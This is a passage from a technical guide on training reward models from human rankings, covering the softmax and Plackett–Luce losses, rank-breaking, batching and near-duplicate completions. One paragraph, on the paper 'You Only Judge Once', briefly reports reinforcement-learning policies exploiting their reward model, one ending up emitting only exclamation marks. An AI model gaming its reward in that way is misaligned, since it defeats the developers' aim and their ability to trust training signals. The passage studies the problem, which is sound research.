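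According to the theorem, the probability that the trained language model produces the popular kind falls to zero as the number of labels grows. This result is so extreme partly because Xu and colleagues multiply the reward by the number of labels but keep the penalty for drifting from the starting model fixed, so the penalty stops mattering. With an ordinary penalty of strength $\beta$, the best language model multiplies the starting model's odds between two completions by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores. In the three-completion example, $y_3$ leads by 0.288. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Ziegler's team used for news summaries, this multiplies the odds in its favour by about 18, ignoring any rescaling of the scores. A model that began by producing the popular kind two times in three would end up producing it about one time in ten, so the ordinary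 penalty softens the result but does not prevent the reversal.

### The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested whether a real reward model would make the same mistake, using a single prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They drew 100 answers from GPT-3.5 and 100 from GPT-4 for training, and the same number from each for testing. GPT-3.5 usually gave one short sentence, and GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also did the labelling. For each label, the researchers told it, with probability 0.7, to pick the best answer for someone who wanted to learn more, and otherwise to pick the best concise answer.

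The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. In one set, each query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They trained a reward model, based on the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, on each set and tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices, which is about as good as possible when the simulated labellers split 70 to 30. The model trained on sets of four answers scored below 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answers higher scores. Both figures are averages over three runs.

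The simulated labellers picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats. If independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) had held, a 70% preference in pairs would have become $7/8$, or 87.5%, with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer to choose from. Since the total stayed at 70%, each GPT-4 answer got about 23% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The softmax loss therefore gives the GPT-3.5 answer a reward 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 answer. The experiment's main contribution is to show that the reward model learned this from the text alone, since it had to work out from the wording which kind each answer was.

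The rest follows from the design, because with three answers of one kind in every query, any majority below 75% will lose. The researchers also fixed each labeller's taste before showing it any answers, so a violation of IIA was nearly certain. They report that other prompts gave similar results, but they present only one, a factual question with a one-line answer, which is more likely to produce near-duplicates than an essay prompt. The answers to an ordinary query come from one model or from several in varying proportions, whereas here they came from two models in a fixed ratio of one to three.

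The experiment shows that a neural network can fail in this way, but not how common the failure is with human labellers. There is some reason to expect violations of IIA in human choices, since *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found them in many datasets from other fields. Violations that only shrink the better completion's lead are harder to notice than those that reverse the preference, and probably more common.

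### Possible remedies

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairs, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help with their own example. A win for $y_3$ becomes one pair in which it beats $y_1$ and another in which it beats $y_2$. A win for $y_1$ likewise becomes wins over $y_2$ and $y_3$, although $y_1$ and $y_2$ were equally good. Since $y_3$ beats $y_1$ in 40% of the choices and loses to it in 30%, the pairwise loss gives $y_3$ a lead of $\log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$, the same as the softmax did. The threshold $F$ is also the same, because the problem is in the recorded choices and splitting them adds no information. A labeller has to compare $y_1$ and $y_3$ directly, or rank them, to supply the missing information.

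Balancing the set, with two completions of each kind, puts the scores in the right order. If 70% of the choices favor one kind, each completion of that kind gets 35% of the choices and each of the others gets 15%. The developer has to know the kinds in advance, which is easy when they correspond to different models. Ziegler and colleagues built their validation queries this way, with two completions from the starting model and two from the model in training, and later added these queries to the training data.

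When the kinds are unknown, the cheapest precaution is to remove near-duplicates before labelling. The developer can turn each completion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and replace any completion that lies too close to another in the set. An extra sample costs much less than a labeller's time, and we learn more from four distinct completions anyway. But the filter can miss completions of the same kind, since three informative answers may use different words and still split the vote of everyone who wants information.

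A developer can also keep the near-duplicates and give them less weight. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang do this for pairwise data in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They weight each completion in the dataset by the share of the space of all possible completions that lies closer to it than to any other in the dataset. A near-duplicate therefore takes most of its weight from the completion it resembles. In their example with three points on a square, adding a close neighbour to a point with weight 0.375 gives the two a combined weight of only 0.420.

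A similar correction for the softmax would multiply each $e^{r}$ by a weight: one half for each of two duplicates and one third for each of three. In the three-completion example, this gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the correct lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$ over $y_3$. The correction would do harm if the labellers' tastes for the two completions were independent, because it would then raise both scores by $\log 2$ for no reason. The weights need testing on real labels before use.

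Procaccia's team also shows that adding a duplicate completion can change the ranking even with direct pairwise comparisons. When people's preferences don't fit a single set of scores, the pairwise loss, with a small penalty on large scores, orders completions by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose 60% of people prefer X to Y, 55% prefer X to Z and 70% prefer Y to Z. X's win rates add up to 1.15 and Y's to 1.10, so X comes first. Adding a duplicate of Z raises X's total to 1.70 and Y's to 1.80, so Y comes first, even though nobody's preference between X and Y has changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulation, where standard RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two options but switched almost entirely to the other when a third was added to the data.

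In the researchers' case study, simulated labellers judged descriptions of Paris, and types of labeller differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. The ordinary pairwise loss gave romance the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, it gave art the highest. The weighted version's rewards barely changed. The researchers don't know how common such duplicates are in practice, and their theory assumes many comparisons of every pair, which reward-model data rarely has.

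Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about the label itself. They replace the independent Gumbel terms with normally distributed ones that can be correlated, so that a person who likes "cat" is also likely to like "feline". They prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal these correlations. In the pet example, every pair splits 50 to 50 whether or not "cat" and "feline" are synonyms. When people choose among all three, the shares are a half and two quarters if the two words are synonyms, and a third each if they aren't. They also prove that best-of-three choices are enough to recover every average score and every correlation, up to a shift and a change of scale.

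On this view, the best-of-four label contains useful information that the softmax loss models incorrectly. Using that information in a reward model is harder than the theorem suggests, because the proof concerns a fixed list of items that appear repeatedly in different sets, while most completions appear only once. The reward model would have to predict from the text alone how strongly people's preferences for two completions are correlated.

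Whichever remedy a developer picks, a small set of direct comparisons between two completions is a good check. If a reward model trained on best-of-four choices predicts these comparisons less well than its accuracy on fours would suggest, similar completions may be splitting the vote. The check works best when the two completions are clearly different in kind, since those are the pairs the softmax loss can teach the model to rank in the wrong order.

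### Letting the labeller reject everything

A best-of-four label can name a winner even when all four completions are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an *outside option*, with which the labeller rejects the whole set. They treat rejection as one more item in the softmax and fix its score at zero, so that it contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the sum. For a set of $K$ completions,

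$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}, \qquad P(\text{none}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

In the running example, the sum rises from 11.475 to 12.475. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 1.524. If the labeller rejects all four, the loss is 2.524, and the gradient lowers every score but lowers B's the most.

The outside option fixes the level of the scores. Its own score stays at zero, so adding 10 to the scores of all four completions would now change the loss. Zeng and colleagues state more generally that once the reward of one reference option is known, only one reward function fits the choices best. The score of a completion becomes the log odds of choosing it over rejecting everything, and a score above zero means that a typical labeller would accept the completion for that prompt. Scores still aren't fully comparable across prompts, since labellers may be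 stricter about a medical question than about a limerick.

Developers can use the zero point to decide when to return nothing. Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews with a 270-million-parameter language model and 10,000 simulated labels, each a choice between two completions and rejection. When they generated more completions per prompt and kept the one with the highest score, average quality rose, but so did the number of bad completions that the reward model scored as acceptable. Over 1,000 prompts, there were 104 of these with one completion per prompt and 210 with 32. Raising the score required for acceptance as the number of completions grew, and checking after each batch of 16, reduced the 210 to 63 but slightly lowered average quality.

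The improvement came from the higher bar, since the comparison used the same reward model with the bar at zero. The simulation created its labels by adding independent Gumbel noise to known scores, so the simulated labellers behaved exactly as the loss assumes. Human labellers may not, and a dataset of real rejections would be a more demanding test. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset of human comparisons, included a label for cases where neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee note that its makers used that label only to discard samples.

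A developer who collects rejections should not change their share of the training data. Suppose labellers reject 40% of the sets, and the developer drops enough of these to reduce their share to 20%. Every completion's score then rises by $\log\bigl((0.8/0.6)/(0.2/0.4)\bigr) = 0.98$, so completions that most labellers would reject can score above zero. It is better to treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model needs more training before anyone collects preferences on its output.

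The option to reject every completion does not solve the problem of similar completions, and it adds a new version of it. Rho and Lee acknowledge that their model still assumes IIA, which they consider tolerable in their setting. If half of labellers would accept a completion, its score should be zero. If they see four near-copies of it together, half will still reject the set. For the softmax to give a rejection rate of one half, $1 + 4e^{r}$ must equal 2, so each copy gets a score of −1.39. The reward model then scores an acceptable completion as a poor one, and comparisons among the copies cannot correct this. If the zero point matters, labellers should therefore accept or reject some completions shown alone, because a set of one has no near-duplicates.

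## Splitting a ranking into pairs and training on them together

Ouyang and colleagues trained on full rankings by splitting each one into all its pairs, a step known as *rank-breaking*, and applying the ordinary pairwise loss to each pair. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting its training labels at the expense of accuracy on new ones. So they changed the batching, keeping all the pairs from each prompt together and using them in a single update.

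### From a ranking to one update

A ranking of $K$ completions contains up to $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The training program scores each completion once, computes the loss for every pair from those scores, and averages the losses within the prompt. In the running example, the labeller ranks A, B, C, D and the model scores them 1, 2, 0 and −1:

| Pair | Lead $d$ | Loss | $1-\sigma(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
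| A over C | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| B over D | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The six losses sum to 2.242 and average 0.374. The misordered pair, A and B, accounts for 59% of the total.

The last column gives the strength of each pair's push on its two scores. A wins three pairs, so its pushes add up to 1.119 upwards. B loses to A but beats C and D, for a net push of 0.564 downwards. C's loss to A and its win over D cancel exactly, leaving the downward push of 0.119 from its loss to B. D's three losses add up to 0.436 downwards. Averaging over the six pairs divides each of these totals by six.

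B therefore receives half of the total downward push. It received 84% under the best-of-four loss because that loss did not count B's wins.

In pseudocode, one pass through the data looks like this:

```
for batch in shuffled_prompts(size=64):
    prompt_losses = []
    for prompt, completions, place in batch:    # place 1 is the best
        K = len(completions)
        r = [score(prompt, y) for y in completions]
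        pair_losses = [-log_sigmoid(r[i] - r[j])
                       for i in range(K) for j in range(K)
                       if place[i] < place[j]]  # ties drop out
        if pair_losses:
            prompt_losses.append(mean(pair_losses))
    update_weights(mean(prompt_losses))         # one update per batch
```

A loss class that the GitHub user shahules786 posted in 2023 has much the same structure. It takes scores the model has already computed, finds where each prompt's completions start and end, and pairs only completions of the same prompt. It treats the earlier completion in each pair as the winner, so the data must list completions from best to worst, and an unsorted list would produce wrong labels without an error message.

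### Reading the printed formula

Ouyang and colleagues print the loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\bigl[\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)\bigr]$$

where $\binom{K}{2}$ is another way to write $K(K-1)/2$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over comparisons drawn from the dataset $D$. Taken literally, this divides by the number of pairs twice. The average over the six pairs in the example is already 0.374, and dividing by six again gives 0.062. If $K$ were the same for every prompt, the extra division would only rescale the loss. But $K$ runs from 4 to 9, and a factor outside the average can't take a different value for each prompt.

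The procedure in the text corresponds to a different formula, in which the average runs over prompts and each prompt has its own $K_x$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{\binom{K_x}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)\right]$$

The sum covers the pairs the labeller ordered. Lambert reprints the original formula, but he explains that each prompt contributes one grouped update, which fits the second version. He also presents the grouping and the division as a single remedy for overfitting, but they serve different purposes, and a developer can use either alone.

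### Why repeated completions matter

Shuffling the pairs can spread a completion from a ranking of $K$ across as many as $K-1$ separate updates. With nine completions, that means up to eight updates for each completion and 36 for the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when trained on the data more than once, and they reasoned that repetition within one pass has the same effect.

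The top completion in a ranking, A, wins every pair it is in. After an update on A over B, the network can reduce its loss on A over C just by recognising A's text, without learning anything about what makes A good. It can also learn to recognise the bottom completion and score it low, because that completion loses every pair. Training on all the pairs from a ranking in one batch prevents this during a single pass through the data, because the gradients for A's pairs all come from the same weights and one update applies them together.

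If every prompt has the same number of completions, the grouped and shuffled versions of the loss add up the same pair losses and so have the same minimum. A network trained on grouped pairs for many passes could still memorise every ranking. To prevent this, training has to stop before the model processes the same text again.

Ouyang and colleagues trained on 33,000 prompts for one epoch. Each batch held 64 prompts and at most 2,304 comparisons, so training took about 516 updates. They report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss" from grouping but give no figures for training with or without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

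The cause of the overfitting is also less certain than they suggest, because part of it may come from extra updates in the shuffled run. The paper doesn't give that run's batch size. If it was 64 pairs, the same data would have required between 3,100 and 18,600 updates, depending on how many completions each prompt had. That is six to 36 times as many as in the grouped run. They used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so the extra updates could have moved the weights much further. With batches of 2,304 pairs, the shuffled run would have made no more updates than the grouped run.

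Their other settings don't resolve this. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that is a small change compared with a sixfold increase in the number of updates.

### How much each prompt should count

If a developer adds up the pair losses instead of averaging them within each prompt, a prompt with nine completions counts six times as much as a prompt with four. Averaging gives both the same weight. This matters most when the number of completions depends on the kind of prompt. If short questions usually get nine completions and long documents get four, a plain sum gives short questions more weight in training.

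Equal weight is a reasonable default, but it throws away some of the benefit of a longer ranking. The right weight depends on how closely the pairs in a ranking are related. A labeller who misreads D and puts it last when it belongs first gets three pairs wrong with one mistake. Three separate comparisons would need three mistakes. The usual formula for samples that come in clusters gives a rough idea of the effect. If any two of $m$ pairs have errors with correlation $\rho$, together they are worth

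$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pairs. At $\rho = 0.1$, the 36 pairs from nine completions are worth 8 independent ones, and the 6 pairs from four completions are worth 4. The longer ranking would then deserve twice the weight of the shorter one. The sixfold weight is right only when the errors are independent, and equal weight only when they are perfectly correlated. The real value lies somewhere in between, and a developer with repeated rankings of the same prompts could estimate it.

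If the labeller ties C and D, five pairs remain, with a total loss of 1.929. Dividing by five, as the pseudocode does, gives 0.386 and keeps the prompt at full weight. Dividing by the original six gives 0.322, so a ranking with more ties counts for less. Dividing by six seems better when ties are common, because a ranking with many ties contains less information about order.

### What shared scoring saves

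Scoring each of the nine completions once takes 9 forward passes through the network, while scoring both completions in all 36 pairs takes 72. For $K$ completions, scoring each one once reduces the number of passes by a factor of $K-1$, which is 8 for nine completions but only 3 for four. A full batch of 64 prompts with nine completions each needs 576 passes instead of 4,608. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, needs less computation by the same factor because the program adds up the gradients for each completion's score before backpropagating them.

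Sharing scores between pairs saves computation but has no effect on overfitting. A program could put all 36 pairs into one batch, score every completion eight times, once for each pair it appears in, and arrive at the same update, apart from any randomness in the network. Only pairs in the same batch can share scores, because a score goes out of date as soon as the weights change.

Training on all the pairs together uses more memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate results for all nine completions until the backward pass. If they don't fit, it can first score the nine completions without storing those results, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each score, and then process the completions again one at a time. That takes 18 forward passes, a quarter of the 72 needed to process each pair separately.

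Cohere saved computation differently for its *Command A* (2025) reward model, by packing several pairs into one long training sequence to reduce the padding that short texts need. Attention masks kept the samples in a sequence from influencing each other. Cohere also kept the number of samples per sequence as even as possible so that they would contribute equally to the loss.

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) presents a reward model for image-and-text tasks that scores several answers in a single pass. Its reward is comparative, so it cannot directly replace a model that scores each completion alone. In reinforcement learning with single-answer reward models, the policy learned to exploit the reward in two of four runs, and in one it ended up producing only exclamation marks. The policy did not exploit the reward in the one run with the multi-answer model, but two of the single-answer runs also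 avoided the problem, so one run is too little to show that comparative scoring prevents it.

### Does a second look always cause overfitting?

The case for grouping is strongest if training on the same text twice makes a reward model worse. Cohere's experience suggests it does, because its reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed in a second epoch. The company therefore trained for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality samples, then on a separate set of about 350,000 better ones.

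Others have found repetition less harmful. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), which built reward models from language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a second epoch improved accuracy in some configurations, but a third brought no strong benefit. Experiments in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) suggest one reason for the difference. Two epochs worked well with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network fixed. The researchers used one epoch when they trained the whole network because it overfitted more easily.

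*A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models for up to five epochs without a significant fall in held-out accuracy. Accuracy can hide overfitting, though. Suppose a model gets a held-out pair wrong by 1 point, for a loss of 1.313. If further training doubles all its scores, the loss on that pair rises to 2.127 while the accuracy stays the same. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so a developer should track both loss and accuracy.

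A second epoch differs slightly from shuffling the pairs from a ranking, because it repeats identical comparisons instead of comparing each completion with new ones. If a model doesn't overfit in a second epoch, it probably won't overfit on shuffled pairs from rankings of three or four completions. It may still overfit on rankings of nine, where each completion appears in eight pairs.

### Leaving out the pairs that follow from others

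In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also encountered overfitting, but dealt with it by dropping pairs. They asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They turned the ratings of more than 5,000 scientists into pairs and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on them.

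A ranking of five hypotheses contains ten pairs. The team kept only the four consecutive ones, from $h_1$–$h_2$ to $h_4$–$h_5$, because it thought the other six could be inferred by transitivity. When it also included inferable pairs, training accuracy reached nearly 90% but test accuracy stayed below 60%.

This contradicts the InstructGPT result only if Bao and colleagues grouped their pairs by scientist. They report the learning rates, margin weights and type of graphics processor, but not the batch size, the number of epochs or whether they grouped the pairs. If the pairs from one scientist were scattered across updates, they reproduced the failure that Ouyang and colleagues described without testing the solution. Dropping pairs also reduces repetition, since each hypothesis appears in four of the ten pairs but in an average of only 1.6 of the four consecutive pairs. The team has released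 its code, so another group could repeat the training with all ten pairs in one update.

The gap between 90% and 60% may also overstate the damage. If the hypotheses are in order of rating, consecutive pairs are the closest and hardest, so adding the others makes the training set easier. The reward model in the running example gets five of all six pairs right (83%), but only two of the three consecutive pairs (67%). Bao and colleagues also removed inferable pairs from the test set, so the easier pairs would not raise test accuracy. Training on consecutive pairs alone gave a test accuracy of about 61%. The improvement on new data could be as small as a point or two, though the team doesn't say how far below 60% the model trained on all pairs fell.

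Many of the dropped pairs may also have been impossible to infer from the pairs that were kept. The team's loss appears to use the same list of pairs for all three qualities, with a separate winner for each. A list sorted by novelty will often be out of order for feasibility. If $h_2$ beats both $h_1$ and $h_3$, those results don't show which of the other two is better. In a randomly ordered list without ties, the first two comparisons settle the third only one time in three, and dropping the third would discard information the rest of the time.

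Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, got nearly the opposite result. Their annotators ranked five replies in role-play conversations, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on different selections of pairs with the same settings:

| Selection from five replies | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the ranking | 4 | Failed to converge reliably |
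| Pairs that include the best or worst reply | 7 | Early gain, then oscillation |
| All pairs | 10 | Rose for two epochs, dipped slightly in the third |

Ding and colleagues blame the failure on weak gradients from closely ranked replies, but this can explain only part of it. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is larger for pairs with close scores than for well-separated pairs, so any weakness would have to come from the similarity of the replies' hidden states. Closely ranked replies are also the hardest for annotators to order, so their labels are probably the noisiest.

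Another experiment supports the second explanation. After the team used majority votes and a second check to remove uncertain labels, the all-pairs model kept its performance throughout training. This suggests that the earlier dip came at least partly from memorising bad labels. Even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five replies, so for the uncertain cases several experts checked only the best and worst. Adding these verified labels improved the model further.

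Ten pairs per prompt give the model 2.5 times as much training data as four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of inferable pairs. It also doesn't test grouping, because the researchers varied only which pairs they included.

A pair that can be inferred from the others adds nothing new about the labeller's order, but it changes the update. In the running example, training only on neighbouring pairs would raise C's score by 0.150, because C scores only slightly above D but already well below B, so the pair with D has the larger effect. With all six pairs, C's loss to A cancels its win over D, and its score goes down. Transitivity alone is therefore a poor reason to drop pairs. It is better to start with all of them in one update and try a smaller selection if the model still overfits.

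### Several pairs per prompt in current tools

Many developers avoid the problem by keeping only one pair per prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a common approach in which an oracle picks the best of $N$ responses, and the developer pairs it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. In the running example, pairing the best with the worst gives A over D, which the model already orders correctly. A random choice would pick B one time in three and expose the model's mistake about A and B. Keeping one pair is reasonable when a language model supplies cheap labels for many prompts, but it wastes much of the work if a person has ranked all the completions.

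The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's open-source training library describes reward-model data in the same form, with one chosen and one rejected completion per example. A developer who turns rankings into such examples and lets the trainer shuffle them recreates the set-up that overfitted for InstructGPT. To prevent this, the developer can write a batching routine that keeps each prompt's pairs together, and can divide each pair's loss by the number of pairs from that prompt. This gives the same update as the grouped method, but a trainer that scores every example separately still needs 72 forward passes for nine completions. Reducing that to nine passes requires a loss function that accepts the scores for all nine completions at once.

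Custom batching is not unusual. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) wrote their own batch-packing algorithm for *ResponseRank* because its loss ranks several comparisons against each other, which must be in the same batch.

Developers testing whether grouping helps on their own data should split the prompts into training and validation sets before forming pairs. If they form the pairs first, A over B may end up in training and A over C in validation. A model that has memorised A will then do well on the validation set, which hides the overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. The shuffled and grouped runs should also have the same number of updates, with the same weight for each prompt. Otherwise a difference between them could come from longer training or from the prompts with the most completions.

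## Fitting the whole ranking at once

The *Plackett–Luce model*, named after work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975, gives a probability to a whole ranking, so a developer can train on the ranking without splitting it. It assumes that the labeller picks the best completion, then the best of those that remain, and so on until only one is left. Each pick follows the softmax from the best-of-four loss. If $\pi(k)$ is the completion in place $k$, the probability of the ranking is

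$$P(\pi \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{\pi(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{\pi(j)}}}$$

The loss is the negative log of this product, which is the sum of the losses for the separate picks. In the running example, the labeller ranks A, B, C, D and the model scores them 1, 2, 0 and −1:

| Stage | Completions left | Labeller's pick | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.237 | 1.440 |
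| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.844 | 0.170 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The total loss is 1.923, so the model gives the ranking a probability of 0.146. Equal scores would give each of the 24 possible rankings a probability of 1/24 and a loss of 3.178.

The first stage is the best-of-four loss. With only two completions, the ranking has a single stage and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability. All three losses therefore fit the same model of the labeller to different amounts of information.

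The loss takes three lines of code once the model has scored each completion:

```
r = scores_in_ranked_order                   # best first
left = flip(logcumsumexp(flip(r)))           # log of the sum over those left
loss = sum(left[:-1] - r[:-1])
```

Each stage of the Plackett–Luce loss uses the scores of all the remaining completions, so a program has to process the whole ranking in one update. This avoids repeated updates on the same completions, which split pairs avoid only when they are grouped in the same batch.

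### How the update differs from split pairs

The gradient on a completion's score is the sum of its softmax probabilities over every stage it takes part in, minus 1 if the labeller ranked it anywhere but last. The table shows the resulting push on each score, where positive numbers raise the score. The pair losses are summed, not averaged.

| Completion | Best-of-four | Plackett–Luce | All six pairs |
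|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.763 | +0.763 | +1.119 |
| B | −0.644 | −0.488 | −0.564 |
| C | −0.087 | +0.068 | −0.119 |
| D | −0.032 | −0.343 | −0.436 |

C's score goes down under pair-splitting and up under Plackett–Luce. Both methods push it up by 0.269 for beating D. Under pair-splitting, the downward push for losing to A cancels this. Under Plackett–Luce, the downward push from A's low probability is split among B, C and D, and B takes most of it because the model scores B highest.

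The totals, 1.923 and 2.242, are not comparable as measures of fit, because the pair loss assigns probability to outcomes that never occur. It treats the six comparisons as independent, which allows 64 possible outcomes. Only 24 of those are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking can't produce.

The Plackett–Luce loss depends on the direction in which the labeller works. If the labeller first discards the worst completion, then the worst of the rest, and each discard follows a softmax on the negative scores, the same ranking with the same scores has a loss of 2.161. Splitting the ranking into pairs gives a loss of 2.242 in either direction. Many people probably sort a list from both ends, so the top-down model is an approximation even for a careful labeller.

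### What the full likelihood gains

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses mathematically. It assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, as if developers trained only the scalar head, and that labellers rank exactly as Plackett–Luce predicts. Under these assumptions, the reward learned with either loss converges to the true reward as the number of rankings grows.

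Splitting a ranking into pairs works even though it ignores the links between them. A Plackett–Luce ranking is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the results. Whether A lands above B depends only on the totals for A and B, so the chance is the Bradley–Terry probability whatever else is in the set. Each pair alone therefore gives the right answer on average, and the links between pairs affect only how quickly the estimate converges.

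Zhu and colleagues show that estimates from the full likelihood have lower variance than those from split pairs when there are many rankings. But their error bounds for limited data include a term that grows with $K^2$ for the full likelihood and not for split pairs, which they attribute to a loose proof. In their simulation, they drew three-dimensional features and weights at random and fitted between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine items. Both estimates converged, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for nine items. They report the errors only as curves.

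The advantage is easy to calculate when all the completions are equally good. A full ranking of $K$ completions then carries as much information as $2(K - H_K)$ separate pairs, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. Splitting the ranking into pairs recovers as much information as $\tfrac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$ separate pairs.

| Completions ranked | Pairs in the ranking | Worth under Plackett–Luce | Worth when split | Extra rankings that splitting needs |
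|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 14% |

The difference is small for rankings of four, but it grows when the completions differ in quality. If one completion is far worse than all the others, estimating its score from split pairs takes about 22% more rankings of four, or 53% more rankings of nine, than fitting the whole ranking at once. When noise lifts such a completion into second place, the pair loss counts its wins over the completions below it as several independent upsets, although they all come from the same accident.

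The table also implies that a ranking of nine should count about three times as much as a ranking of four. A plain sum over pairs would count it six times as much, and InstructGPT's averaging counts the two equally. Summing the Plackett–Luce stages gives roughly the threefold weight automatically.

A best-of-$K$ choice uses only the first stage and gives as much information as $2(1 - 1/K)$ pairwise comparisons when the completions are equally good. That is 1.5 pairs for four completions, and never more than 2 however many the labeller reads. Consistent with this, *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that, for finding the best item in a fixed list, asking only for the winner of a larger set doesn't reduce the order of magnitude of the number of queries. Asking for the top $m$ in order does reduce it, and *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives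 algorithms for ranking a whole list whose upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to $1/m$. Similarly, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports that, in simulated driving and moon-landing tasks, learning from full rankings of three options worked as well as learning from the best of five.

### Ties and missing pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs gives the right scores only if the right pairs are used. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank*, explain that some selections of pairs give the wrong scores even with unlimited Plackett–Luce data, because the outcome of the ranking affects which pairs the developer sees.

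Take three completions X, Y and Z with strengths $e^r$ of 4, 2 and 1, so that the true odds of X over Z are 4 to 1. Listing the six possible rankings with their probabilities gives the odds that each selection would show:

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of X over Z in the data |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 4 |
| The best against each of the others | 4 |
| Each of the others against the worst | 5.8 |
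| Neighbours only | 2.75 |
| The best against the worst | 8 |

Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking, as Bao and colleagues did with their scientists' ratings, makes the completions look more alike than they are. X and Z are more likely to be neighbours when Z beats X than when X beats Z, so this method drops a larger share of X's wins than of Z's. Pairing the best with the worst, a common shortcut, doubles the odds. In this example the order of the scores stays the same but their spread changes, which matters in reinforcement learning. A developer who wants one pair per ranking should pair the best completion with a random other one.

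Ties are harder to handle with the full likelihood. If the labeller ties C and D at the bottom, the calculation can stop after the second stage, for a loss of 1.610. If the labeller ties A and B at the top, the program has to add the probabilities of both orders, which gives a loss of 0.778. A tie among five completions requires adding the probabilities of 120 orders. Khetan and Oh propose keeping groups of tied items together up to a chosen size, so that a developer can trade computing time for accuracy. Developers who split rankings into pairs usually drop the tied pairs. This takes little computation, but it can introduce the same kind of bias, since a tie at the top leaves only comparisons against the completions below it.

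### Trials of the two losses

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, view splitting more favourably, in a setting where the algorithm chooses which completions the labeller ranks next. Their method, M-AUPO, builds each set from the completions whose rewards it is most uncertain about. They prove that with $T$ rankings of $K$ completions and $d$ features, the completions it finally chooses fall short of the best ones by an amount of order $d/\sqrt{TK}$, ignoring logarithms and terms that fade faster. Earlier guarantees, including Zhu and colleagues', got worse as $K$ grew. The main term is the same for the whole-ranking and split-pair losses, but a secondary term is smaller for split pairs.

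Lee and colleagues say that splitting takes less computation. The saving is in choosing the sets, because under Plackett–Luce the algorithm has to average over possible rankings, which it can only approximate. The update takes $K$ times as much computation with split pairs, because their algorithm makes one small update per pair. Neither difference matters much to a developer training a neural reward model on rankings already collected, because both losses then need one forward pass per completion and the arithmetic on the scores is negligible.

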